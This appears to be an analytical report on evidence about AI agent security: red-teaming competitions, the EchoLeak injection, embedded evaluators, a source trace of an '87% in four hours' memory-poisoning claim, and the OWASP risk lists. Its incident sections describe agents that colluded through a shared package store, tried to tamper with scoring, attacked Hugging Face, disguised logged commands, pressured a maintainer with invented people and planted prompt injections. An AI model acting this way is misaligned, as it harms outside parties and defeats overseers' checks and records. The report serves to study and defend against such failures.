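Outsiders can also test many companies' models at once. Gray Swan did this in March and April 2025, a year before the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

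Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The organisers report an average of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions rather than attempts. They also report a rate of 100%, meaning every model repeatedly failed on every type of forbidden behaviour.

The per-attempt rate is almost the same as in the later competition, where about 3.2% of attempts succeeded. This doesn't show that agents made no progress in a year, because the later competition used newer models and allowed only indirect injections that the agent concealed from its user. Participants in the 2025 competition could also attack by chatting with the agent directly, which worked much less often (5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect injections).

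The judging was more independent than in most vendor tests. Gray Swan sells security testing, and AI companies helped sponsor the event, but the UK institute and its US counterpart coordinated the evaluation. Software made the first decision on each attack, and experts from the institutes could review it if a participant appealed. Participants presumably would not appeal when an attack was wrongly accepted, so any remaining mistakes probably made the total slightly too high.

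The organisers then ran 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks worked on 20–60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they worked on nearly all behaviours for most models. This is good evidence that the weaknesses were not peculiar to one company's product, but weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed, because the organisers kept only attacks that had already succeeded.

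They planned to keep this collection on a private leaderboard so that developers couldn't train models to recognise the attacks. This keeps the test useful for longer, but outsiders can't rerun it and have to trust the people who do.

### What a patch confirms

A company whose product fails a test is in some ways the best judge of whether the failure is real. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a business's emails and documents. If an attacker sent an employee a single email and Copilot later drew on it to answer the employee's question, Copilot could leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft gave the flaw an official identifier, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

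Microsoft had good reason to dispute the finding if it was wrong, and its engineers could examine the product's code. Their fix is therefore strong evidence that the failure was possible in the product as customers used it. A repeat of the demonstration by a second security company would have added less, since that company might have had the same commercial interest as the first.

Microsoft has fixed Copilot, but it is still unknown how often the security failure would occur in tests or how often it occurred in actual use. Outsiders can no longer test the old version because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. Microsoft's statement about customers is reassuring, but it can cover only what the company's records would have revealed.

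Customers should also treat a patch as the removal of one known attack. If Microsoft blocks the route by which data left Copilot, the model may still follow a stranger's instructions, and an attacker may find another way to extract data.

### Outside evaluators and what they can publish

Most retests use whatever a company offers to customers. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside the companies, where they can see unreleased models, internal records and tests the companies chose not to publish.

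Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look 'Under the Hood' with Employee-Level Access", 2026). Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

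METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much evidence redaction can remove. It covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not the security of agents. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The evaluators state that they could freely share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They list which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

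A committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. White (2026) declined for Anthropic in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. METR's independent judgement is worth a good deal, but readers currently lack the evidence they would need to form their own.

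OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

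Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that promise.

None of these arrangements is designed to measure how often injected emails hijack a customer's agent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the one that is probably closest to a retest of a company's own figures. Over six weeks, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring rule instead of doing the task. A similar review of prompt-injection tests could answer questions that vendors leave open, such as how many other tests they ran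 before choosing which to publish.

### How agents came to attack Hugging Face

Outside investigators have also examined a real failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

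OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. It isn't always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all downloaded software packages from the same internal store, where users could see each other's activity. Agents looking for a way to cheat on impossible tasks noticed the others there and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

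Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they expected the scoring program to read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, but the agents looked for ways to get round it by replacing the target software, changing the records or tampering with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts, and about 700 agents took part. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

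The count of 700 agents that joined the attack can't easily be turned into a rate. They would be 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and about 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Neither percentage would mean much, because the agents didn't decide independently, so the attack counts as one event when estimating how often such incidents happen. Once the agents could communicate, an idea from one could reach hundreds, and a single agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

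The investigation also has limits. The investigators studied about 1,300 very long records and had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that they considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate when choosing some of their wording, but they stand by their conclusions.

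### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident while comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents on seven models try to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 occasions, in 10 of the 122 runs, when agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

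No agent broke out of its isolated environment. The testers had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see what the models could do. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also contributed by leading the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when a proper solution was available.

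In both incidents, therefore, some agents couldn't complete their tasks as intended, and testers had provided a connection for fetching software. No outsider hijacked an agent in either incident.

The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, so about 8% of runs were affected, not the 16% that dividing 19 by 122 suggests. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. The other was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models had no such actions in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. But a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without incident about 12% of the time, so this doesn't show that all five were safer.

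The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained line of activity. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood they were affecting the real world. It plans to have METR review the incident independently.

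### What the simulations had left out

Most published simulations of agent security begin with an attacker who plants instructions for an agent to read. In both incidents, the agents caused harm, or tried to, while working on tasks their operators had given them, and nobody had planted any instructions. An attack success rate can't measure such a failure because there is no attack to count. If the property-management office asks its agent to obtain a signature that a tenant has refused to give, a perfect score on an injection benchmark is no evidence that the agent won't forge it.

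In the UK case, an agent planted its own prompt injections for other companies' AI systems to read. Tests that only use the agent as a target of injections don't measure how likely it is to plant them.

Some earlier studies came closer to what the OpenAI agents did. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an agent that couldn't do a task properly also responded drastically, by wiping its own email set-up. Malicious messages also spread between agents on Microsoft's platform, but researchers wrote the first one and Microsoft had provided the channels, whereas the OpenAI agents built their own channel and divided up the work.

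Abdelnabi and colleagues described part of the problem in May 2026, two months before either incident. They argue that an agent capable of finding flaws in software can also find them in the benchmark, and that this may be easier than solving the task. In their invented example, an agent told to look for flaws in a set of programs instead breaks into the computer running the test and copies the answers. They cite an audit in which agents exploited weaknesses in every task of two well-known programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The audit included agents instructed to cheat, so it shows that every task can be exploited, not how often agents cheat unprompted.

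Cheating can distort a security figure without anyone noticing. A vendor might report that its agent found 90% of the flaws in a benchmark when the agent had looked up many of the answers online. An agent can also get credit by accident. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an agent that gets credit for finding a flaw when its own faulty testing program crashes, because the scoring rule counts any crash as a finding.

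Records of what an agent did may also be unreliable. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had disguised some of their actions by making one command look like another. The disguises were small in scale, but they could mislead a person or language model that relies on such records to judge an agent. Testers can reduce this risk by logging an agent's actions from outside its environment, where the agent can't change the log.

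Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest hiding random values where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the testers know not to trust its score. They also propose paying for a deliberate attempt to cheat on the benchmark before it is used. If an agent told to cheat can't do so with, say, $10,000 of computing, a high score in an ordinary run is more likely to be genuine. After its incident, the UK institute decided to restrict internet access, monitor agents during each run and check that tasks have a proper solution. Any vendor running a simulation with capable agents could reasonably do the same.

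### Detections and incident records

Both incidents happened during tests, so they are weak evidence about the attacks ordinary businesses face. Security companies that scan customers' traffic have the most direct evidence of those attacks. At one such company, Check Point, detections of indirect prompt injection rose roughly fivefold in spring 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed.

A detection rate of 1% can describe very different situations. Suppose a filter scans 50,000 messages and flags 500. If none of those are false alarms, it has found 500 injections. But if only five of the messages are hostile and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will also flag about 500. A fivefold rise could mean that attackers became more active, that the company made its filter more sensitive, or that it gained customers who attract more attacks.

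Even a correctly detected attack may not have succeeded, because many filters block what they detect. Successful attacks are more likely to be among those the filter missed. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that skilled attackers can get past most filters, so a detection count probably includes a large share of the clumsy attacks and few of the best ones.

Incident records leave out much more. A hijacked agent appears in a public record only if somebody notices the damage, traces it to the agent and decides to publish it. Nobody knows how often each of these happens, but suppose, for illustration, that victims notice half of all incidents, trace half of those to an agent and publish a fifth of the ones they trace. Then only 5% become public, and 20 recorded incidents would represent about 400. If victims noticed only a tenth, the same 20 would represent about 2,000. Injections that leave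 the user with a normal-looking summary must be especially easy to miss.

The UK institute's experience suggests that even specialists can overlook failures. Its agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but its staff did not find out until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged an unusual transfer of data. They are now checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. A property-management office with eight employees and no security team would be much less likely to notice such failures.

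Records can also make failures look more common than they are. Someone compiling a list could enter the institute's 19 actions as 19 incidents, or count an event again each time a news site covers it. Incident collections, including the one the security nonprofit OWASP uses for its risk lists, are therefore better for learning what kinds of failure occur than for comparing how often they occur.

A company with access to customers' traffic could produce a much better estimate. It could take a random sample of all the messages that agents read, including those its filter passed, have people look for injections, and check what each agent did next. The sample would have to be large if injections are rare. For example, if one in 10,000 messages contained an injection, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

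## How the claim of 87% in four hours spread

Most businesses can't sample their agents' traffic on that scale, so they rely on published figures, such as the claim that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of downstream decisions within four hours. Stellar Cyber, a security company, describes the simulation in one sentence. It attributes the research to Galileo AI, which sells software for testing and monitoring agents, but gives no title, author or method.

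### Six versions of the claim

At least five other pages repeat the figure. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, includes it in the memory poisoning section of its guide *Agentic AI security explained*. CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, is entirely about it. Nino's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* shares much of that post's text and appears on a blog promoting n1n.ai, which provides access to language models. Rotalabs, which researches agent memory, opens an article with the figure. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* repeats it without naming a source.

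Four of the six pages are undated, so the order in this table is approximate.

| Page | Date | Wording | Named source | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar Cyber | Undated; copy stored 1 September 2026 | "a single compromised agent poisoned 87% of downstream decision-making within 4 hours" | Galileo AI, "December 2026" | Earliest version found, if a Hashnode excerpt dates it correctly |
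| Vectra AI | Undated; one of its tables is marked January 2026 | "87% of downstream decisions became compromised within four hours of initial memory poisoning" | Galileo AI, December 2025 | Makes memory poisoning the cause; drops "simulated" |
| CyborgNinja1 | Undated | "87% of the agent's decisions show measurable deviation" | Obsidian Security | An hour-by-hour attack on one agent |
| Nino | 5 February 2026 | "87% of Systems Fail in 4 Hours" (headline) | Obsidian Security | Turns a share of decisions into a share of systems |
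| Rotalabs | Undated; cites a January 2026 paper | "Within 4 hours, 87% of downstream decision-making was poisoned" | Galileo AI, December 2025 | "a limited number of agents" |
| Intelligibberish | 26 March 2026 | "can compromise 87% of downstream decision-making within 4 hours" | None | Puts it beside an unrelated failure rate of up to 87% |

Stellar Cyber uses the 87% figure to illustrate cascading failure. In its example, one agent checks a company's vendors, a second places orders and a third pays, so downstream decisions are those made by other agents. Vectra AI attributes the figure to memory poisoning, which is a different failure. An attacker can take over an agent without touching its memory, and an agent may never read a false note in its memory. When Microsoft tested an email assistant, the assistant didn't read the false note in six of ten cases.

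CyborgNinja1 goes further by describing the attack hour by hour. An attacker first emails the agent some meeting notes containing hidden instructions. In the first hour, the agent saves the "key points" to its memory. By the second hour, these are biasing its work on unrelated tasks, and by the fourth, 87% of its decisions have gone astray. CyborgNinja1 attributes these steps to research by Obsidian Security, another security company, but doesn't explain how many decisions the agent made or how anyone measured the deviation. The experiment also now has only one agent, so the "downstream" decisions are that agent's own later ones.

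CyborgNinja1 adds that Vectra AI cited the finding, but Vectra AI's page credits Galileo. The post describes the cascade as "measured, documented" and recommends ShieldCortex, an open-source tool that filters what enters an agent's memory. Nino repeats the timeline and also credits Obsidian. Someone who read only Nino's headline would think testers had attacked many systems and 87% had failed.

Rotalabs stays closer to Stellar Cyber's version. It adds that the simulation had few agents and suggests that real systems, with dozens or hundreds, could fare worse. None of the six pages gives the number of agents. A larger system wouldn't necessarily fare worse, because in a chain where each agent reads only the previous agent's output, adding agents lowers the average share that become corrupted.

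The 87% in Intelligibberish's headline comes from a study of ordinary task failures, although it looks like another distortion of the claim. The four-hour claim appears further down, and a reader could easily think the two figures support each other. The article seems to draw heavily on vendors' pages. One sentence about cascades is almost identical to one in Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*. The article also reports a "documented case" in which three agents made conflicting decisions about a customer and corrupted a database, but Galileo's blog presents the same story as a hypothetical, introduced with "Let's say".

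None of the six pages that repeat the figure gives a title for the research, and Rotalabs's list of five works for further reading doesn't include Galileo's. If the other five pages all trace back to Stellar Cyber's sentence, they add no evidence for the figure.

### The date of the research

The copy of Stellar Cyber's page stored on 1 September 2026 dates Galileo's research to December 2026, which was then three months away. Vectra AI and Rotalabs give December 2025, which is almost certainly correct if the research exists.

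Other dates in the same copy have the same problem. It cites work by the security companies Lakera and Barracuda from November 2026, and by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 from October 2026, but Rotalabs dates the Unit 42 work to October 2025. The page also gives security chiefs deadlines in the first and second quarters of 2026 for some improvements, even though the article is about "late 2026".

Someone probably updated the article by changing 2025 to 2026 throughout. This suggests that nobody checked the sentence against its source during the update, though it wouldn't make the 87% wrong. The new publication date was still in the future, which would have misled anyone trying to find the research from this copy.

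### The search for an original

Ten searches (eight of the web, one of research preprints and one of news) found no Galileo or Obsidian publication that describes the simulation. Only one of the ten targeted Obsidian, so the evidence is weaker for Obsidian than for Galileo.

The most promising candidate for the original source was an article on Galileo's blog dated 21 December 2025, the same month that Vectra AI and Rotalabs give for the source. *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Prevent Cascading Errors* (Wells, 2025) discusses this kind of failure at length and quotes many statistics, but it describes no simulation in which one compromised agent corrupts the others, and it contains no claim about 87% of decisions or four hours.

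Galileo sells monitoring for systems of agents, so a result like this would have been very good advertising. Wells works on Galileo's marketing team. If Galileo had published the simulation that month, an article by that team on cascading errors would probably have mentioned it, although company blogs sometimes overlook their company's research.

Galileo had the means to run such a test. In April, Bronsdon (2025) wrote in *How to Secure Multi-Agent Systems From Adversarial Exploits* that Galileo's platform included a simulation environment for testing attacks. Bronsdon also described M-Spoiler, a framework used to show how one malicious agent could manipulate the joint decisions of debating agents.

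On 1 November, Galileo (2025) published another article, which covers corrupted memory and communication failures between agents. It mentions "sleeper injections" that survived restarts and kept affecting an agent long after the original attack. The article is early enough to have influenced all six pages, so it is worth checking closely if the search continues.

The searches found no report. This is reasonable evidence that Galileo never published one where a search engine would easily find it, but much weaker evidence that Galileo never ran a simulation. It could have run one for a customer, or described one in a webinar, a sales presentation or a page it later deleted, and the searches would probably have missed it.

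### A possible misreading

One possible explanation is that someone garbled Wells's article, but there is no direct evidence for this. Wells warns that without checks between agents, "a single compromised agent can poison your entire workflow". Elsewhere, Wells reports coordination delays of over 4 seconds with eight or more agents and, in the next sentence, failure rates of 41% to 86.7%. A person or a language model summarising the article carelessly could have rounded 86.7% to 87%, turned seconds into hours and attached both numbers to the compromised agent.

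The match could also be a coincidence. Wells quotes more than a dozen numbers, so someone looking for an 87 and a 4 had a fair chance of finding something close. Articles on this subject often warn about a single compromised agent. The explanation also doesn't account for Stellar Cyber's phrase "in simulated systems", because Wells mentions simulation only as a way of testing agents before launch.

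The dates are a bigger problem. Stellar Cyber's post *Top Agentic AI Security Threats*, on the blogging site Hashnode, is a short excerpt of its article. The post's identifier may begin with a timestamp, which would mean the post was created on 11 December 2025, ten days before the date on Wells's article. If Stellar Cyber's article already contained the claim by then, the claim can't have come from the version that Galileo dates to 21 December.

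The excerpt doesn't settle this, because it is only a few lines long and doesn't include the 87% figure. Stellar Cyber could have added the claim later. The excerpt refers to "late 2026", so either somebody edited it after December 2025 or the original article discussed the year ahead.

Wells's article may also have had an earlier version. The label on its banner image has a different title, ending in "How to Fix Them". Plushcap, an index of company blogs, has an entry with that title, *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Fix Them*, which includes the 86.7% figure. This suggests that Galileo renamed the article, but doesn't show when it first appeared.

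A copy of Stellar Cyber's full page saved between 11 and 20 December 2025 would be the most useful evidence. If it contained the claim, the source would have to be an earlier version of Wells's article or something else. If it didn't, the misreading would be more likely but still unproven.

### Where the 86.7% comes from

The 86.7% figure clearly comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 paper by Cemri, Pan and colleagues. Wells attributes the figure to studies of 1,642 execution traces, and both numbers match the paper. Galileo evidently knew the paper, since Plushcap's *Why do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail* lists a separate Galileo post with the same title.

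A trace is a record of what the agents wrote and did during a run. According to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), the researchers collected traces from seven systems: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. A run failed if the agents didn't achieve what they were asked to do. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 87% across the systems, so 86.7% is the worst system's result, not an average.

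Nobody was attacking these agents. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types, which Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* groups into three categories, including faulty design and misalignment between agents. The most common type was repeating a step (15.7% of failures), followed by acting in a way that didn't match the agent's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). If the property-management office's three agents kept rechecking an invoice and never paid it, that would be a failure of this kind. It would be a nuisance, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had hijacked the agents.

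The paper's results have also changed in the retelling. The researchers ran popular agent systems on test tasks, but Wells describes the traces as coming from "production" systems, and Intelligibberish adds that these were "handling real workloads". Wells also attributes 42% of failures to specifications, 37% to coordination and 21% to verification. The detailed shares that Meiklejohn lists add up to about 44%, 32% and 24%, so the two probably used different versions of the paper.

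Meiklejohn contrasts this paper, which studied failures as they happened, with *MAS-FIRE* (2026), which caused faults deliberately. Causing faults deliberately is much closer to what the 87% claim describes. *MAS-FIRE* introduced 15 kinds of fault into three systems running on GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3. One test involved telling an agent to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, apparently because GPT-5 follows instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

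The arrangement of the agents mattered too. Systems that passed work from one agent to the next were extremely vulnerable, while those that went back over their work scored 79–91%. *MAS-FIRE* appeared in February 2026, too late to be the source of the claim. But a figure of 87% for agents in general means very little if the choice of model can move a result from 6% to 71%.

### What the claim can support

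As it stands, the claim shows only that several companies and bloggers attribute such a result to Galileo or Obsidian. It doesn't give a rate that applies to other systems or, without a demonstration to examine, even show that the failure is possible. Better evidence that it is possible comes from Microsoft's platform, where a malicious message spread through six agents in minutes, and from the simulated chemistry laboratory, where a false message to one agent sometimes led to an explosion.

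The wording is also ambiguous. "Within 4 hours" could mean that 87% of all decisions made during the four hours were corrupted, or that the share had reached 87% by the end. Under the second reading, if the agents make decisions at a steady rate and the corrupted share rises evenly from zero, only about 44% of all their decisions over the four hours are corrupted.

None of the six pages reports how the same agents performed without an attack, either. This matters because teams of agents often fail on their own, as Cemri, Pan and colleagues found. If 87% of a team's decisions are wrong after one agent is compromised, the attack accounts for 82 percentage points when 5% are normally wrong, but only 37 when half are. The missing comparison wouldn't matter if the testers counted only decisions they could trace to the planted information, but the pages don't define "poisoned" or "compromised",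 so it's unclear whether they did.

The number of decisions is also missing. A result of 87% could mean as few as 13 decisions out of 15. Even thousands of decisions from a single run would be weak evidence of what would happen in another, because every error could stem from the same early mistake.

The property-management office can't count on having four hours to react either, because the speed of the spread depends on how often its own agents act. Having someone phone the plumber to confirm any change of bank details would help whatever the true percentage is.

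Galileo could make the claim far more useful by publishing the original research. Besides the details that any security test should disclose, readers would need to know how many agents the simulation had, which ones read each other's output, how often they acted and how the testers compromised the first one. They would also need the definition of a poisoned decision, the number of decisions in each run, the results of every run and a comparison run with no compromised agent. Records of the messages between agents would let outsiders check whether the corruption spread from one to the next.

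The decision may now rest with Cisco. Lin announced in *Splunk Observability + Galileo* that Cisco had completed its acquisition of Galileo. Cisco could look for the simulation in Galileo's records and ask the people who worked there in December 2025. If Galileo never ran it, a short public statement saying so would give Stellar Cyber, Vectra AI and Rotalabs good reason to remove the figure.

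## How simulation results reach the OWASP rankings

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, ranks cascading failures among the ten main security risks of AI agents. Some commentary quotes the 87% claim just after explaining this, so a reader could easily assume that the ranking rests on that figure or on similar simulations.

According to Respan, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, auditors and large customers treat OWASP's documents as a baseline, even though they have no legal force and OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body. If vendors' findings affect which risks OWASP lists, or in what order, they also affect what many companies test and buy.

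### Two lists for two kinds of system

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The third edition of its older Top 10 for LLM Applications came out in early August 2026. According to Respan, the LLM list applies while a language model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies instead once the model can call tools, remember things between sessions and affect other systems.

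If the property-management office used a model only to summarise leases for its staff, the LLM list would cover it. The office's email agent falls under the agentic list, but OWASP recommends reading both lists because many real incidents are on the boundary between them.

Entry numbers can confuse buyers because they change between editions. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition, meaning that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. In the 2026 edition, it is Unbounded Consumption, which covers runaway computing costs. A product that "covers LLM06" could therefore address either problem. OWASP's website added to the confusion. On 12 August, the list's main page still showed the 2025 edition and stated that there was no newer one, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* ("Overview") (Eric, 2026).

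### Who wrote and reviewed the agentic list

OWASP (2025) credits the agentic list to more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies, who worked on it for over a year. One of its leaders, Keren Katz, manages AI security at Tenable, which sells security software. Another, John Sotiropoulos, heads AI security at Kainos, an IT services company.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names eleven members of the expert board that reviewed the list. Six work for Cisco, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services or Zenity, which sell agents, services for running them, or products for securing them. A seventh runs a security consultancy. The other four are from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and the Institute for Ethical AI.

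Most of these reviewers therefore had a commercial interest in the subject. Zenity benefits when customers worry about agents, while Microsoft and Amazon also need customers to trust the agents they sell. But these companies employ many of the people who know most about how agents fail, so a list written without them would probably be worse.

The press release ends with 19 endorsements. Only one is from a government employee, Apostol Vassilev of NIST, and at least five are from people who sat on the review board. Some endorsements are also advertisements. HUMAN's, for example, names its product AgenticTrust and describes what it can do for customers. Another endorser, Ken Huang, contributed to the list and both contributed to and endorsed Adversa AI's scorecard of 100 agents. The community is fairly small, so praise from several members doesn't amount to several independent checks.

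Neither the launch post nor the press release explains how the ten entries were ordered. The numbers ASI01 to ASI10 look like a ranking, but without a published method the office can't conclude that tool misuse (ASI02) is more likely or more harmful than cascading failures (ASI08).

### The evidence for each entry

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for six of the ten entries.

| Entry | Example in the launch post | Type of evidence |
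|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak | Security company's demonstration |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Amazon Q | Attempted attack on real users |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | None | |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit | Security company's demonstration |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | AutoGPT remote code execution | Researchers' demonstration |
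| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Gemini memory attack | Researcher's demonstration |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None | |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | None | |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None | |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Replit | Real incident |

Four of the six examples are demonstrations, and the other two are real incidents. In the Amazon case, someone added an instruction to Amazon's coding assistant telling it to delete users' files, and the instruction reached a released version, though Amazon said no customers were harmed. In the Replit case, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database. None of the examples is a simulation with a success rate, so OWASP's case for the list does not visibly rely on percentages like those vendors advertise.

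Vendors' demonstrations contribute to the rankings. Aim Security found EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the start-up Invariant Labs found the GitHub exploit. Both were reasonable examples of possible failures. But Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the ten risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, so that example shows what researchers could do to Copilot rather than what its users had experienced.

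### Cascading failures and the 87% claim

The launch post supports ASI08 with one sentence about false signals that spread through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". It doesn't specify whose pipelines they were or what the impact was.

Security companies have explained the entry in more detail. According to SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM*, the original fault can be a corrupted tool or a spoofed message as well as something the model made up. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists four common patterns:

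- One agent makes a bad plan and another carries it out automatically.
- False information stays in an agent's memory and affects later plans, even after its source has gone.
- A poisoned update makes other agents act on false alerts.
- An agent that manages software releases sends a tainted version to every agent connected to it.

Neither OWASP's launch post nor its press release mentions the 87% claim. The claim is also very unlikely to have influenced OWASP's decision to list cascading failures. OWASP (2025) dates the document to 9 December 2025, after more than a year of work, and Vectra AI and Rotalabs date Galileo's research to the same month. Galileo would have had to share the result in advance for it to influence the list or appear in its first version.

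The OWASP list probably influenced the use of the 87% figure, not the other way around. Once OWASP had made cascading failures an official category, companies explaining it needed a striking example, and the figure was available. The list may then have made the figure seem better supported than it was, even though OWASP hadn't endorsed it.

### How the LLM list combines votes and incidents

OWASP has disclosed more about how it ordered the 2026 LLM list. Earlier editions relied entirely on a vote by practitioners. For the new one, OWASP (2026) says it tested practitioners' judgement against "thousands of real-world incidents".

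Steve Wilson, who founded the list and is an executive at the security company Exabeam, gave the exact numbers to ReversingLabs, another security company. The project collected 7,714 records from public databases of software vulnerabilities and one database of harm caused by AI. It then built programs called classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. They sorted 6,639. The other 1,075, about 14%, didn't contain enough detail.

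The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders didn't want one unusual year of incidents to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered a quarter large enough to change an entry's rank when votes and incidents differed widely.

| Risk | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
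| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | New in 2025 | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | New in 2025 | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

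Several entries had different names and a narrower scope in earlier editions. Misinformation, for instance, was called Overreliance in 2023.

Two entries ranked very differently in the practitioner vote and the incident data. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

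### What the weighting does to the order

Suppose the incidents put prompt injection twelfth. If OWASP simply averaged the two ranks using its weights, prompt injection would get

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75,

where a lower number is better. With equal weights, it would get 6.5.

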